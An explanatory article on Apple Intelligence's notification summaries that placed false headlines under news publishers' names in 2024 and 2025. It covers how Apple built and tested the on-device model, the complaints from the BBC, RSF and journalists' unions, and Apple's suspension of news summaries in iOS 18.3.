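# Apple Intelligence news summaries and the BBC complaint

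## The feature and the false headlines

Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac that Apple first released in October 2024. One feature uses Apple's own language model to write notification summaries, short texts that replace the previews of one or more app alerts on the lock screen. It also summarised alerts from news apps, and between November 2024 and January 2025 it put false headlines on people's phones under the names of the BBC, the New York Times and other publishers. In the best-known case, some BBC News readers saw a headline saying that Luigi Mangione, then the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had not reported that he had. After complaints from the BBC and journalists' organisations, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It later brought them back,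 with warnings, in iOS 26.

### What a user saw

When an app sends several alerts in a row, an iPhone stacks them. With summaries on, the top of the stack showed a single block of text that reduced each alert to a few words, separated by semicolons. Tapping the block opened the stack and showed each alert as the publisher wrote it, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*. Readers who didn't open the stack saw only the summary.

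The summaries looked like the publisher's own text. Gizmodo pointed out that the app's official icon appeared next to them, so a summary of BBC alerts appeared beside the BBC's logo. The only sign that Apple's software had written the words was a small symbol, which heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* describes as an arrow and two lines of text. Daring Fireball (2025), a blog about Apple, argued that even users well aware that they had opted in could reasonably presume that such a summary was BBC reporting. That seems right, because knowing that Apple writes some of the text on a lock screen does not help much unless the user also notices the symbol on each summary.

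When Apple (2024) released the feature to the public on 28 October, it presented summaries as a way to scan "long or stacked notifications" for key details, using a busy group chat as its example. But an editor has already cut a news alert down to the one thing that matters, so it contains little that a reader can do without. Fowler (2025), the technology columnist of the Washington Post, had used the feature since an early test version in the summer of 2024. He found its garbled versions of private messages funny, but saw a greater risk when it garbled the news. According to one summary he received, Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, for president.

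### Who had it, and when

The third test version of iOS 18.1, released in August 2024, let developers try notification summaries for every app. Until then, the feature had covered only Apple's Mail and Messages. MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024) quotes a caveat from that version's settings screen: "Summary accuracy may vary based on content."

Apple released the summaries to the public on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1, for devices set to US English. On 11 December, iOS 18.2 added support for the English of the UK, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa (Apple, 2024). Someone in London could have had the summaries since October by switching their phone to US English, which worked in most regions, but Apple's launch for British users fell in the same week as the Mangione summary. The only iPhones that ran the feature were the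 four iPhone 16 models, the iPhone 15 Pro and the 15 Pro Max. It also ran on iPads with an A17 Pro or M1 chip or later, and on Macs with an M1 or later.

Under iOS 18.1 and 18.2, users had to switch on Apple Intelligence themselves, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable* explains. Once they had done so and finished the set-up, summaries were on for all compatible apps unless they chose otherwise, according to MacRumors' *iOS Notification Summaries Lost in Translation*. A user who posted *While first going through the Apple Intelligence setup page* (2024) on Apple's support forum on the day of release recalled a set-up screen that asked which apps to summarise, and regretted not having ticked them all. Press reports from the time look contradictory because they describe different steps. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over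 AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* describes summaries as enabled by default, while Sky News' *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* (2025) refers to users who had opted in.

The people who received false headlines had agreed to use Apple Intelligence, though not necessarily for news. Apple only began switching it on automatically with iOS 18.3, the same update that removed the summaries from news apps. Publishers never had a say. Tangermann's *Apple's AI Is Constantly Butchering Huge News Stories* quotes a post by Fowler, who wrote that news organisations had "no power over what iOS does" to their alerts.

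### "Luigi Mangione shoots himself"

Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was fatally shot outside a Manhattan hotel on 4 December 2024. Police arrested Mangione in Pennsylvania five days later, and he was still a suspect when the false summary appeared. He admitted the shooting on 14 August 2026, when he pleaded guilty in federal court to two counts of stalking resulting in death. Miller (2026) reports in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* that a federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026. New York state's case against him, which includes a charge of second-degree murder, remains open. His lawyers argue that New York law forbids a second prosecution for the same act, and they want the state court to dismiss the case. He is due before that court on 10 December.

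The BBC's alert concerned a hearing in Pennsylvania. It began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", added that he was fighting extradition to New York, and invited readers to follow the story live. On at least one iPhone, Apple's model shortened this to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The same summary continued with "Syrian mother hopes Assad pays the price" and "South Korea police raid Yoon Suk Yeol's office", both of which were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. A reader who knew that the Syrian and Korean items were true would have had some reason to trust the false one before them.

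In December the BBC published only the summary, and 9to5Mac remarked that without the original notification nobody could see where the model had gone wrong. BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* included the text of the alert in January. The alert has the phrase "CEO shooting suspect" directly before Mangione's name and doesn't mention an injury to him or a new shooting. Judging only from this wording, a plausible guess is that the model dropped the chief executive but kept the shooting and Mangione, which left the suspect as the only person the shooting could concern. The summary reduced the nineteen-word alert to four words that described an invented event, and it omitted the actual news of the outburst, the court and the extradition.

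### A warrant, a semi-final and another tennis player

The feature had made a similar error before the Mangione summary. On 21 November 2024, before the feature had officially reached Britain, Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, posted a screenshot of a summary of three New York Times alerts that began "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had that day issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and the newspaper had reported the warrant, but nobody had arrested him. The model overstated a real event rather than inventing one. It presented the warrant as an arrest, although a warrant against a sitting head of government may never lead to one.

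Two more errors reached BBC readers on Friday 3 January 2025. Users of the BBC News app saw "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship", followed by accurate clauses on South Korea and on flu. Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final on the Thursday night and was not to play the final until Friday evening, as BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains. The summary announced an outcome early. (Some later retellings have it that the whole tournament had yet to begin. Only the final had.)

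Within hours, some users of the separate BBC Sport app read that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish. The BBC had run a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, and the effect of his openness on the sport, and BBC News took this to be the origin of the false line. If so, the summary attributed Reis da Silva's nationality and news to a far more famous tennis player. Of all the summaries in the affair, this one perhaps had the most obvious potential to harm its subject, because it attributed to a living person a statement about his private life that he had not made. The same notification correctly said that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the darts final.

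### Sky News, the Telegraph and the Washington Post

By mid-January, other newsrooms had examples too. Classic FM (2025) carried a Sky News report of 14 January that compared the original headlines of three Sky stories and one Daily Telegraph story with their summaries.

| Publisher | What the publisher reported | What the summary stated | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky News | Jess Phillips, a British minister, said a new national inquiry into grooming gangs was possible "if victims ask for one" | Phillips had called for a new inquiry | Statement overstated |
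| Sky News | Gisèle Pelicot explained, after the convictions in the mass rape trial, that she had gone to court "for my children and grandchildren" | Pelicot "defended her convictions" | Wrong person |
| Sky News | A court had jailed a prison officer whom a film showed having sex with a prisoner | "prison officer filmed having sex with inmate" | News left out |
| Telegraph | "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | Wrong person |

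Pelicot was the victim in the trial, and the people convicted were the men who had raped her. "Her convictions" can also mean her beliefs, so the line is less clearly slanderous, but there was nothing in the headline about her defending her beliefs either.

The Telegraph case is the most instructive of the four, because every word of the summary appears in the headline, in the same order. Deleting "Blow to" and "as supermarket giant" from the headline leaves a grammatical sentence that reverses Prime Minister Starmer's position. A model can therefore produce a false report just by removing words. A check for words or names that aren't in the original might have caught the Nadal error, but it would have missed this one.

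On 15 January 2025 Fowler received a summary of alerts from the Washington Post, his own newspaper. According to the summary, Pete Hegseth, the nominee for defence secretary, had been "fired", Trump's tariffs were affecting inflation, and Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio, the nominees for attorney general and secretary of state, had been confirmed. Fowler wrote on the social network Bluesky that Apple Intelligence had got "every fact wrong", and Fast Company Middle East's *It's time for Apple to press pause on its AI news summaries* agrees that no clause matched its original. Fowler's article in the Post made a narrower claim, listing only the errors about Hegseth, Bondi and Rubio. The two confirmations are further outcomes announced early, since the Senate had not yet decided on either nominee. The Hegseth clause is harder to classify. Tangermann reads it as a claim that Fox News, Hegseth's former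 employer, had fired him, and adds that the story behind the alert did not report this. Neither Fowler's article nor the Fast Company piece prints the alerts, so the comparison rests mainly on Fowler's account.

### Which of these are hallucinations

Much of the coverage described the errors as hallucinations. BBC News, in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, explains the word as cases where an AI model "makes things up". Because a summary can be compared with its source text, a hallucination in a summary can be defined more exactly as model output that the source text does not support.

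The Mangione, Netanyahu, Littler and Nadal clauses all meet this definition, as do the Phillips, Pelicot and Starmer summaries. The looser gloss fits some of them badly. Nobody would naturally call the Starmer line made up, since it consists entirely of the Telegraph's own words, but the headline does not support it. The definition also makes the truth of the claim irrelevant. A report of a semi-final does not support the statement that Littler has won the championship, even if he went on to win it a few hours later.

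The prison officer summary is the clear exception. It was accurate, but it left out the court's sentence, which was the reason for the alert. *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, gives a similar but less certain case, a summary about a "vaccine lawyer" who was helping to pick health officials. The lawyer opposes vaccines. One can call the phrase merely vague, or say that an ordinary reader would take it to mean roughly the opposite of the truth. Such omissions are easy to overlook when counting hallucinations, and they can mislead just as much.

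### How far the screenshots go

Almost all the public evidence consists of screenshots that journalists and readers took of their own phones, and its quality varies. The BBC published images of the Mangione, Littler and Nadal summaries, but could not independently verify the picture of the Netanyahu one, and the New York Times declined to comment. BBC News also mentions a second faulty summary of a New York Times story, on 6 January 2025, about the anniversary of the Capitol riot, but does not give its wording. The pictures with the Sky News report are mock-ups, according to their captions, which survive in a copy on the site Newsio. The exact text of the source alerts for Netanyahu and Nadal is also missing, so readers can compare those summaries only with the stories that presumably lay behind them.

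It is also impossible to tell how many people saw any given error. The model condensed whatever alerts were waiting on a particular phone, and BBC News thought most people's summaries were probably unique. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood the summaries to be generated on the device. Publishers could not see the summaries their readers got, and would typically learn of a bad one when somebody posted a picture of it. Tangermann writes that the feature "consistently" generated false information and pushed it to millions of users, but no published count supports this.

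The error rate is just as unclear. Five of the eight clauses in the three BBC screenshots were accurate, but the screenshots are not a representative sample, because people share a screenshot when something in it is wrong. Daring Fireball found the mistake rate "very low" in daily use and the summaries very useful. Pixel Envy found misleading ones just by scrolling through that day's notifications, and switched the feature off for news apps. Both impressions may be accurate, since the two writers had different apps on their phones. Apple was better placed to know the rate, because users could report a faulty summary from the device, but it did not disclose how many reports it had received or how many news summaries had been wrong.

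## How Apple built and tested the summaries

However, Apple had published one measurement of the summaries' quality three months before it released the feature. Its technical report of 29 July 2024, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, covers the two language models behind Apple Intelligence, a small one that runs on the phone and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. The report describes how Apple trained the small model to summarise notifications and how often human graders found the results poor. An article on Apple's machine-learning website (Apple, 2024) covers the same ground more briefly. Both describe the system as it stood that summer. Apple has since released new models, which *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes.

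### A model small enough for a phone

The on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Pike points out in *It's Good for Apple, and Okay for You* that running the model on the phone lets Apple use its own chips, supports its privacy promises, and saves it the server costs of summarising a billion users' notifications. But the model has to share the phone's memory with everything else, and 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence summaries are imperfect* puts that memory at 8 gigabytes.

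To get a capable model of this size, Apple started with a 6.4-billion-parameter model and removed part of its inner layers. It then trained the smaller model on 6.3 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments, using a method called distillation. At each step, the training target combined the actual next token with a larger model's prediction, which got 90% of the weight.

Next, Apple compressed the weights, which would have taken up about 5.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. It stored most of them as 4-bit references to a table of 16 shared values, and used 2 bits in some layers. The average was about 3.7 bits per weight, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes in total. This caused some loss of quality, "moderate" according to the technical report, so Apple trained a small add-on to recover it. According to Apple's web article, the resulting model was as accurate as the uncompressed one, but according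 to the technical report, its performance was only "much closer" to the uncompressed model's.

### The summarisation adapter

Apple's design teams wrote specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. The on-device model was good at summarising in general, but Apple had difficulty getting it to follow these specifications, so the company trained an adapter for the task, which is a small set of extra weights that the phone loads on top of the model. The model's own weights don't change, and the phone can swap in a different adapter when another feature uses the model.

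Apple used a common method called LoRA, which adds a correction to each of the model's large matrices, or grids of numbers. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes far fewer numbers to store. A square matrix of the model's width, 3,072 by 3,072, holds about 9.4 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16, the size Apple found best, needs 2 × 3,072 × 16, or about 98,000. A whole adapter, the full set of these corrections, takes up only tens of megabytes.

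Apple trained the small model's adapter on many texts, each paired with a summary written by Apple's larger server model rather than by editors. The texts came from public datasets, outside vendors and Apple's own staff. The technical report does not mention whether any of them were news alerts.

Apple then filtered these machine-written summaries. Rule-based filters removed those that broke simple requirements for length, formatting, point of view or voice. Model-based filters used another model to check harder requirements such as entailment, which means that the summary must be true if the original text is. News of an arrest warrant does not entail an arrest, so a perfect filter would have removed a training example that made the same mistake as "Netanyahu arrested". The filtering left about a tenth of the data.

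The small model also tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a text instead of summarising them. The server model did not do this, so Apple used it to summarise a large set of such texts and added the summaries to the training data.

Apple did all of this filtering before release, on training examples. Neither of its texts describes a similar entailment check on the summaries that the finished model wrote on people's phones. Apple did run what it calls guardrail models on the input and output of its features, but these looked for harmful content, based on 12 categories such as hate speech and graphic violence. In the technical report, Apple also promises that content related to self-harm will always get "special care". The false headline about Mangione shooting himself would seem to fall under self-harm, but it reached readers anyway, perhaps because blocking mentions of shootings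 would make the summaries of little use for news.

### "Do not hallucinate"

In the summer of 2024, a Reddit user found a set of prompts, the written instructions given to a model, in a test version of macOS 15.1. One prompt contained the lines "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." After the Mangione summary, AppleInsider's *BBC cries foul over Apple Intelligence headline notification summarizations* cited these lines as a safeguard in Apple Intelligence. A reader could easily conclude that the model had been given these instructions for news summaries and had not followed them.

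The instruction not to make things up belonged to a different feature. The prompt's file name, given in Willison's *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (2024), ends in "MailReplyLongFormRewrite", and the prompt asks the model to turn a draft into a polished email reply. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence prompts found in the Mac beta* also links the instruction to Smart Reply, which drafts email replies. There is no sign that Apple gave the notification summaries the same instruction. It might not have helped much, since a model that cannot detect its own fabrications cannot reliably follow it.

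The prompts for summaries are more relevant to the false headlines. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* quotes one for messages, in which Apple instructs the model to prefer clauses to complete sentences and to stay within ten words. Other levels of summary allowed twenty words or three sentences. For notifications and stacks of notifications, Apple asked for names, places and dates, and for a focus on the topic shared by all the notifications. Willison at first took the prompts as evidence that Apple did not use adapters for these tasks, but added a correction that an adapter can be tuned to work with a particular prompt. Apple may well have used both prompts and adapters.

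### What the graders found

Apple judged the summaries with human graders, all of them full-time employees with a degree in a writing-related subject. They had to complete training and keep scoring well against Apple's internal standards. Each grader had the specification, the original text and the summary, and rated the summary as good, neutral or poor on five dimensions:

- Composition covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and brevity.
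- Comprehensiveness is whether the summary captures the essential points.
- Groundedness is whether the original supports everything in the summary. Details that are "exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate, or hallucinated" count against it.
- Following instructions means meeting the style and format requirements for that type of summary.
- Harmfulness is whether the summary contains unsafe content, as Apple's list of harms defines it.

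A summary was rated good only if it was good on all five criteria, and poor if it was poor on any of them. Apple used 750 responses for each of the three uses (emails, messages and notifications), with a mix of single texts and stacks. It compared its model with three freely available ones, Google's Gemma-7B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B. The notification results below were read from Apple's chart, taking the bars in the order of its legend. The neutral share is what remains after subtracting the good and poor shares.

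| Model | Good | Neutral | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model with adapter | 74.9% | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 60.9% | 26.2% | 12.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 56.6% | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.7% | 24.0% | 48.3% |

Apple's model came first on both measures, although all three rivals are larger. Its lead in producing good summaries is far too big to be chance. Its lead over Gemma in avoiding poor ones is less secure, because with 750 responses, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. On emails, by the same reading of the chart, 7.2% of the Apple model's summaries were poor, compared with 4.5% of Gemma's. Apple's model did worst on messages, where 15.9% of its summaries were poor.

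The comparison also favoured Apple somewhat. Graders marked every summary against Apple's specifications, and Apple's model had an adapter trained on them. The technical report mentions no such training for the other three models, so a rival could lose marks for departing from the specifications even when its summary was accurate. The test shows that Apple's adapter worked better for Apple's purpose than an off-the-shelf model would have, but the ranking has little bearing on whether the summaries were good enough to put under a newspaper's name.

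Apple acknowledges in its web article that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable". It also tested the adapter on examples chosen to make it fail, and reported that it did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of them. That test checked whether summaries made disturbing material worse, so it doesn't show how often a harmless text about a darts semi-final becomes a false report about the final.

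Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, acknowledged in June 2024 that the results would be "short of 100%", according to AppleInsider. Outside developers had only about two months to test the summaries of news alerts before the public release.

### A 10% rate over twenty summaries

Because people receive many notifications, even a 10% rate of poor summaries makes them likely to see one. If someone reads 20 summaries, each with an independent 10% chance of being poor, the chance that none is poor is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of at least one poor summary is therefore about 88%, and the expected number is two.

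This does not mean that 88% of such readers would see a false headline, because a summary could also be poor due to its grammar or format, or because it left out the main point. Apple did not publish the results for each dimension, so the share that was poor on groundedness could be anything from zero to 10.0%. Some of the 15.1% in the neutral group may also have contained a mild exaggeration. A reader commenting under TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable?* (2025) guessed that 1 to 2% of summaries had been wrong, giving mostly examples from email, one of which falsely announced a friend's death. One person's guess is weak evidence, but even a 1% error rate would give someone who sees 20 summaries a day about an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in a day and about a 76% chance in a week.

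The 10% figure is also not specific to news. Apple's sample covered notifications of varying types and lengths, and Apple reported no separate figure for news alerts, which may be easier or harder to summarize than the average notification. The calculation also assumes that one poor summary doesn't make another more likely. In practice, errors probably cluster, because some people get far more of the difficult notifications than others. Clustering would lower the share of people who see at least one poor summary among 20, but raise the average number those people see.

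### Where an error could enter

Apple does not appear to have published a cause for the false headlines. In its statement of 6 January 2025, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025), Apple described the features as a beta and promised a clearer label, but did not explain what had gone wrong. AppleInsider had called the cause unknown in December. The explanations below are inferences from the system's design and the wording of the errors.

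The news alerts were already short, so cutting almost any word loses some meaning, as happened with the Telegraph's headline about Starmer. TidBITS compares summarising to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, as a JPEG file does with a photograph. Another commenter there observed that the phone compresses text that has already been compressed once. A tight word limit would make the loss worse. The three clauses of the Mangione summary totalled 19 words, just under the twenty-word limit that AppleInsider describes, though nothing public confirms that this limit applied to news.

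9to5Mac explains that the model also worked only from the text of the notification, not the full article. Summaries in the Mail app drew on the whole email and were, in the writer's experience, much more accurate. Apple's own figures support this only in part. Emails had fewer poor summaries than notifications (7.2% against 10.0%) but also fewer good ones (71.3% against 74.9%), and the two kinds of summary had different specifications. Brian Thompson was killed months after Apple described the model and a week before the British launch, so the model had almost certainly learned nothing about Mangione in training that could make up for the missing article.

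Two proposals would give the model more context. In *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That's not enough*, Snell (2025) suggested that Apple eventually summarise news from the full article. 9to5Mac suggested that publishers send the model a story's opening paragraph without showing it to the reader. Either might have prevented the Littler error, since an article would have made clear that the final was still to come. The Mangione error is harder to attribute to missing context. The BBC's alert called Mangione a suspect and described an outburst outside court, and someone who read only that alert would not have concluded that he had shot himself.

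Stacking may also have contributed to the errors. A stack of messages from one group chat usually has a common subject, while a stack of BBC alerts may have none, but the instructions AppleInsider found asked the model to look for one. TidBITS adds that a stack can contain several versions of a story that changed between alerts. Snell wanted Apple to handle related and unrelated notifications separately. This is sensible, but the published errors give it only limited support. In the Mangione summary, the clauses on Syria and South Korea were accurate, and the false clause contained nothing from them. The error in the Starmer line could likewise have arisen from a single headline.

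9to5Mac partly blames the model's small size, and a larger model might well have done better, because Apple's server model did not share the small one's tendency to answer questions. But size cannot fully explain the errors, because the larger rival models did worse in Apple's test. Apple published no notification score for the server model, which would have been the most useful comparison. The server model's mistakes could also have affected the summaries on the phone, if the filters missed them and they ended up in the adapter's training data.

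Nothing in the process was likely to stop an error, whatever its cause. A BBC editor approves an alert before it goes out, but nobody approved the summary that replaced it. Willison concluded that giving headlines to a language model without human review is irresponsible. But human review would have been hard to add to this design, because anyone at Apple who read the summaries would also have seen users' notifications.

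AppleInsider noted that the same privacy left Apple with little feedback beyond the reports users chose to send. In a later post, *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple described a partial solution. It creates artificial texts that match broad patterns in users' data, without collecting users' own emails, and can then test its models on more representative material. Apple planned to use the method to improve email summaries.

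## The complaints and the suspension

The BBC complained to Apple about the Mangione summary and announced the complaint on 13 December 2024, two days after the British launch, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024). A spokesperson told BBC News that the corporation had contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem", and that audiences had to be able to trust anything published under the BBC's name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment and gave no public answer for another 24 days.

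### RSF asks for removal

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press freedom organisation, wanted Apple to remove the feature rather than fix it. Vincent Berthier, the head of its technology and journalism desk, made the demand on Wednesday 18 December, as Reilly reported in *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports*. RSF added that generative AI was not yet mature enough to inform the public reliably and "should not be allowed on the market for such uses". Apple could remove the feature itself, but only lawmakers could impose a market ban. According to 9to5Mac's *Call to ban Apple Intelligence summary feature after Luigi Mangione error*, RSF's statement was vague enough to cover anything from the summaries to all of generative AI.

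RSF objected that language models choose words according to probabilities. In Berthier's view, "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", and RSF concluded that this "automatically disqualifies" AI as a reliable technology for news tools aimed at the general public. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that always chose its most probable word, leaving nothing to chance, could still write false summaries. The test should be how often the summaries are wrong and whether anyone catches the errors in time. RSF had a good case on both counts, since Apple's own graders had rated one notification summary in ten as poor and nobody checked the summaries on people's phones.

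RSF had not always ruled the technology out, either. Its policy paper *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) calls for chatbots that answer questions about the news to give "robust assurances" of accuracy, which would be pointless if relying on probability disqualified them from the start. The paper also lists among RSF's projects Spinoza, a language model developed by and for the media, though this could be consistent with the December statement because journalists can check what Spinoza writes.

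RSF also said that Apple Intelligence had proved unreliable in "less than forty-eight hours", a remark quoted in Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. RSF was counting from the British launch. By then, Americans had had the feature for six weeks, and the false Netanyahu summary was nearly three weeks old.

The argument about harm is more convincing. Berthier said that false reports under an outlet's name damage its credibility and threaten people's right to reliable information. Readers who believe a false report are misinformed whether or not they discover the error, and those who discover it may trust the BBC less, although the BBC did nothing wrong. Reilly observed that outlets using AI to help write their articles have at least chosen to do so, whereas Apple's summaries appeared under the outlets' names without their agreement. Under RSF's 2023 Paris Charter,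 a set of ten principles on AI and journalism, rights holders must make the reuse of their content conditional on respect for its integrity, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024). The BBC had no way to set such a condition for its alerts.

### The gap in the AI Act

Berthier also said that the EU's AI Act had failed to class information-generating systems as high-risk, which left a legal vacuum that lawmakers had to fill immediately.

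He was right about the classification. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use falls within one of eight sensitive areas, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists in its guide *High-risk AI systems*. They include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, but not news. The closest area, justice and democratic processes, covers systems intended to influence elections, but Apple did not design its summaries to sway voters.

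"Vacuum" is an exaggeration, though. RSF notes in its own paper that the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format. Software can use that mark to identify where a text came from, but it doesn't help a person glancing at a lock screen or show whether the text is true.

RSF had found a real gap in the law, but filling it would have made no difference to the BBC's complaint. High-risk status would not have forced Apple to remove the feature, because the Act allows companies to sell high-risk systems as long as they assess them, test them and reduce the risks. The high-risk rules would also have come too late. When RSF made its statement, even the Act's first prohibitions were not due to apply until February 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, and in May of that year the EU institutions reached a political agreement to postpone the ones for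 these eight areas to December 2027, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. The dispute was also largely British, and Britain is outside the EU. Within the EU, the summaries officially ran only on Macs at the time, according to heise online's *Threat to journalism*.

### Apple's reply

The false summaries about Luke Littler and Rafael Nadal on 3 January 2025 led to a second round of complaints. A BBC spokesperson told BBC News that Apple had to fix the problem "urgently" because it had happened several times.

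Apple said on Monday 6 January that its features were in beta and that it was continuously improving them with user feedback. It said that receiving the summaries was optional and that users should report unexpected ones. An update "in the coming weeks" would make it clearer when a text was a summary by Apple Intelligence. T3's *Apple promises to fix Apple Intelligence feature that's causing concern* noted that the update would not necessarily change the algorithm behind the summaries.

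This was a reasonable answer to a dissatisfied iPhone owner but a poor one to a publisher, because an owner could turn the summaries off, while the BBC could not turn them off for its readers. The reporting button relied on people recognising an error, and someone who believed that Mangione had shot himself had no reason to press it. Calling the feature a beta was a weaker defence because Apple had released it to the public, not just to testers, and had made Apple Intelligence the focus of its iPhone 16 promotions, as a New York Times report in The Star notes (*Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications*, 2025).

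Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian who sits on the board that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, objected in particular to the beta argument. According to BBC News, he told BBC radio that trust in news was low enough without "giant American corporations" using it as a test product. He called the technology "out of control" and wanted Apple to withdraw a product that was "clearly not ready".

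The National Union of Journalists (NUJ), which represents journalists in the UK and Ireland, also called for removal. Its general secretary, Laura Davison, said that the public should not have to second-guess the accuracy of the news, and asked for "action that goes beyond an update". Prolific North's *NUJ backs BBC over Apple Intelligence 'fake news' summaries* carried this statement the day after Apple's reply. Taken literally, Davison asked Apple to remove all of Apple Intelligence, including features unrelated to news, such as the writing tools. MLex's *Apple must remove AI news feature over misinformation, UK journalists' union says* (2025), which dates the union's official statement to 8 January, reports the demand as covering only the news feature. MLex also reports that the union backed the BBC's calls to stop the alerts. The BBC may have made such calls in private, but its public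 statements asked Apple to fix the problem or address it urgently.

Other newsrooms were complaining too. By 14 January Sky News had raised concerns with Apple about its reputation and trust in the news. Classic FM reported that when Sky asked for comment, Apple sent it a link to a BBC article about the promised label. The NUJ told Sky that the feature "must be revoked".

### Would a label have helped?

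RSF rejected the promised label the day after Apple announced it. Berthier said it "doesn't fix the problem at all" and only transferred responsibility to users, who would have to check whether the information was true.

Readers can check a summary against the original alerts with a tap, but if they do this every time, they gain nothing from the summary. If they check only when a summary looks odd, they will miss plausible errors such as "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship", which looked normal on the day of the final. Tech.co's *Apple Promises to 'Improve' AI News Labelling After Complaints* adds that a label encourages caution only in people who know that AI can be wrong.

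A clear label would have helped the publishers by showing readers whom to blame for a mistake, but it would have solved only part of their problem. Readers who know that Apple wrote "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" will still assume that the BBC reported it, because a summary of BBC alerts is a claim about what the BBC has reported. They will still have false beliefs about both Mangione and the BBC's reporting. A label would have helped Nadal even less, because the statement about his private life was false whoever had written it.

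RSF had made a similar argument about deepfakes in its policy paper, calling transparency alone "insufficient" because a fake can harm people even when they know it is fake. People who make deepfakes often mean to deceive, and Apple did not, but a label can fail in the same way in both cases.

On 7 January, the designer Mantia (2025) proposed in *AI Summaries* that Apple stop rewriting headlines. Mantia argued that summarising a headline always removes context that the publisher thought necessary. If Apple wanted to limit a stack of notifications to three lines, it could show three original headlines, each cut off at the end of its line. Mantia also questioned the need to save space, since people can scroll and the lock screen has little else to show.

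Cutting the text from the end would have prevented the Mangione error. The BBC's alert began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", and cutting it anywhere after his name would not have produced a false statement. The Telegraph's "Blow to Starmer" would also have stayed at the front of its headline. But cutting from the end can remove conditions, which writers often put last. Sky's headline said that there could be a new inquiry into grooming gangs "if victims ask for one", and a cut before those words would have lost the condition, much as Apple's model did. Unlike a summary, which looks complete, a shortened headline usually ends in three dots that show something is missing.

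An opt-out might also have satisfied publishers. RSF's policy paper had asked for such a right, which would let media organisations decide whether AI systems may use their content. The BBC could have withdrawn its own alerts and left other publishers to decide for themselves. But in the statements the press quoted during these weeks, none of the BBC, RSF or the NUJ asked Apple for an opt-out.

### What iOS 18.3 changed

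On 16 January, Apple released the third test version of iOS 18.3 to developers, and a public test version followed that afternoon. It contained the clearer labelling Apple had promised, but it also switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple said it was working on improvements and would include them in a future update. The suspension applied worldwide (Hersey, 2025, *Apple suspends generative AI news summaries worldwide amid media pressure*). Apple did not say why it had changed its mind in the ten days since its first reply. A BBC News analysis called the suspension a rare U-turn for a company that often doesn't respond to criticism.

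Miller's *iOS 18.3 temporarily disables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for select apps, more* lists the changes:

- Summaries on the lock screen now appeared in italics. Apple kept the small symbol that had marked them before.
- The screen for turning summaries on made it clearer that the feature was a beta, and the settings warned that summaries "may contain errors".
- Users could turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen, by swiping on a notification and tapping "Options".
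- Apps in the App Store's News & Entertainment category no longer got summaries. Their ordinary notifications still arrived.

All other apps, including messages and email, kept their summaries. The italics and warnings, the remedy Apple had first proposed for news, therefore applied only to apps that the publishers had not complained about.

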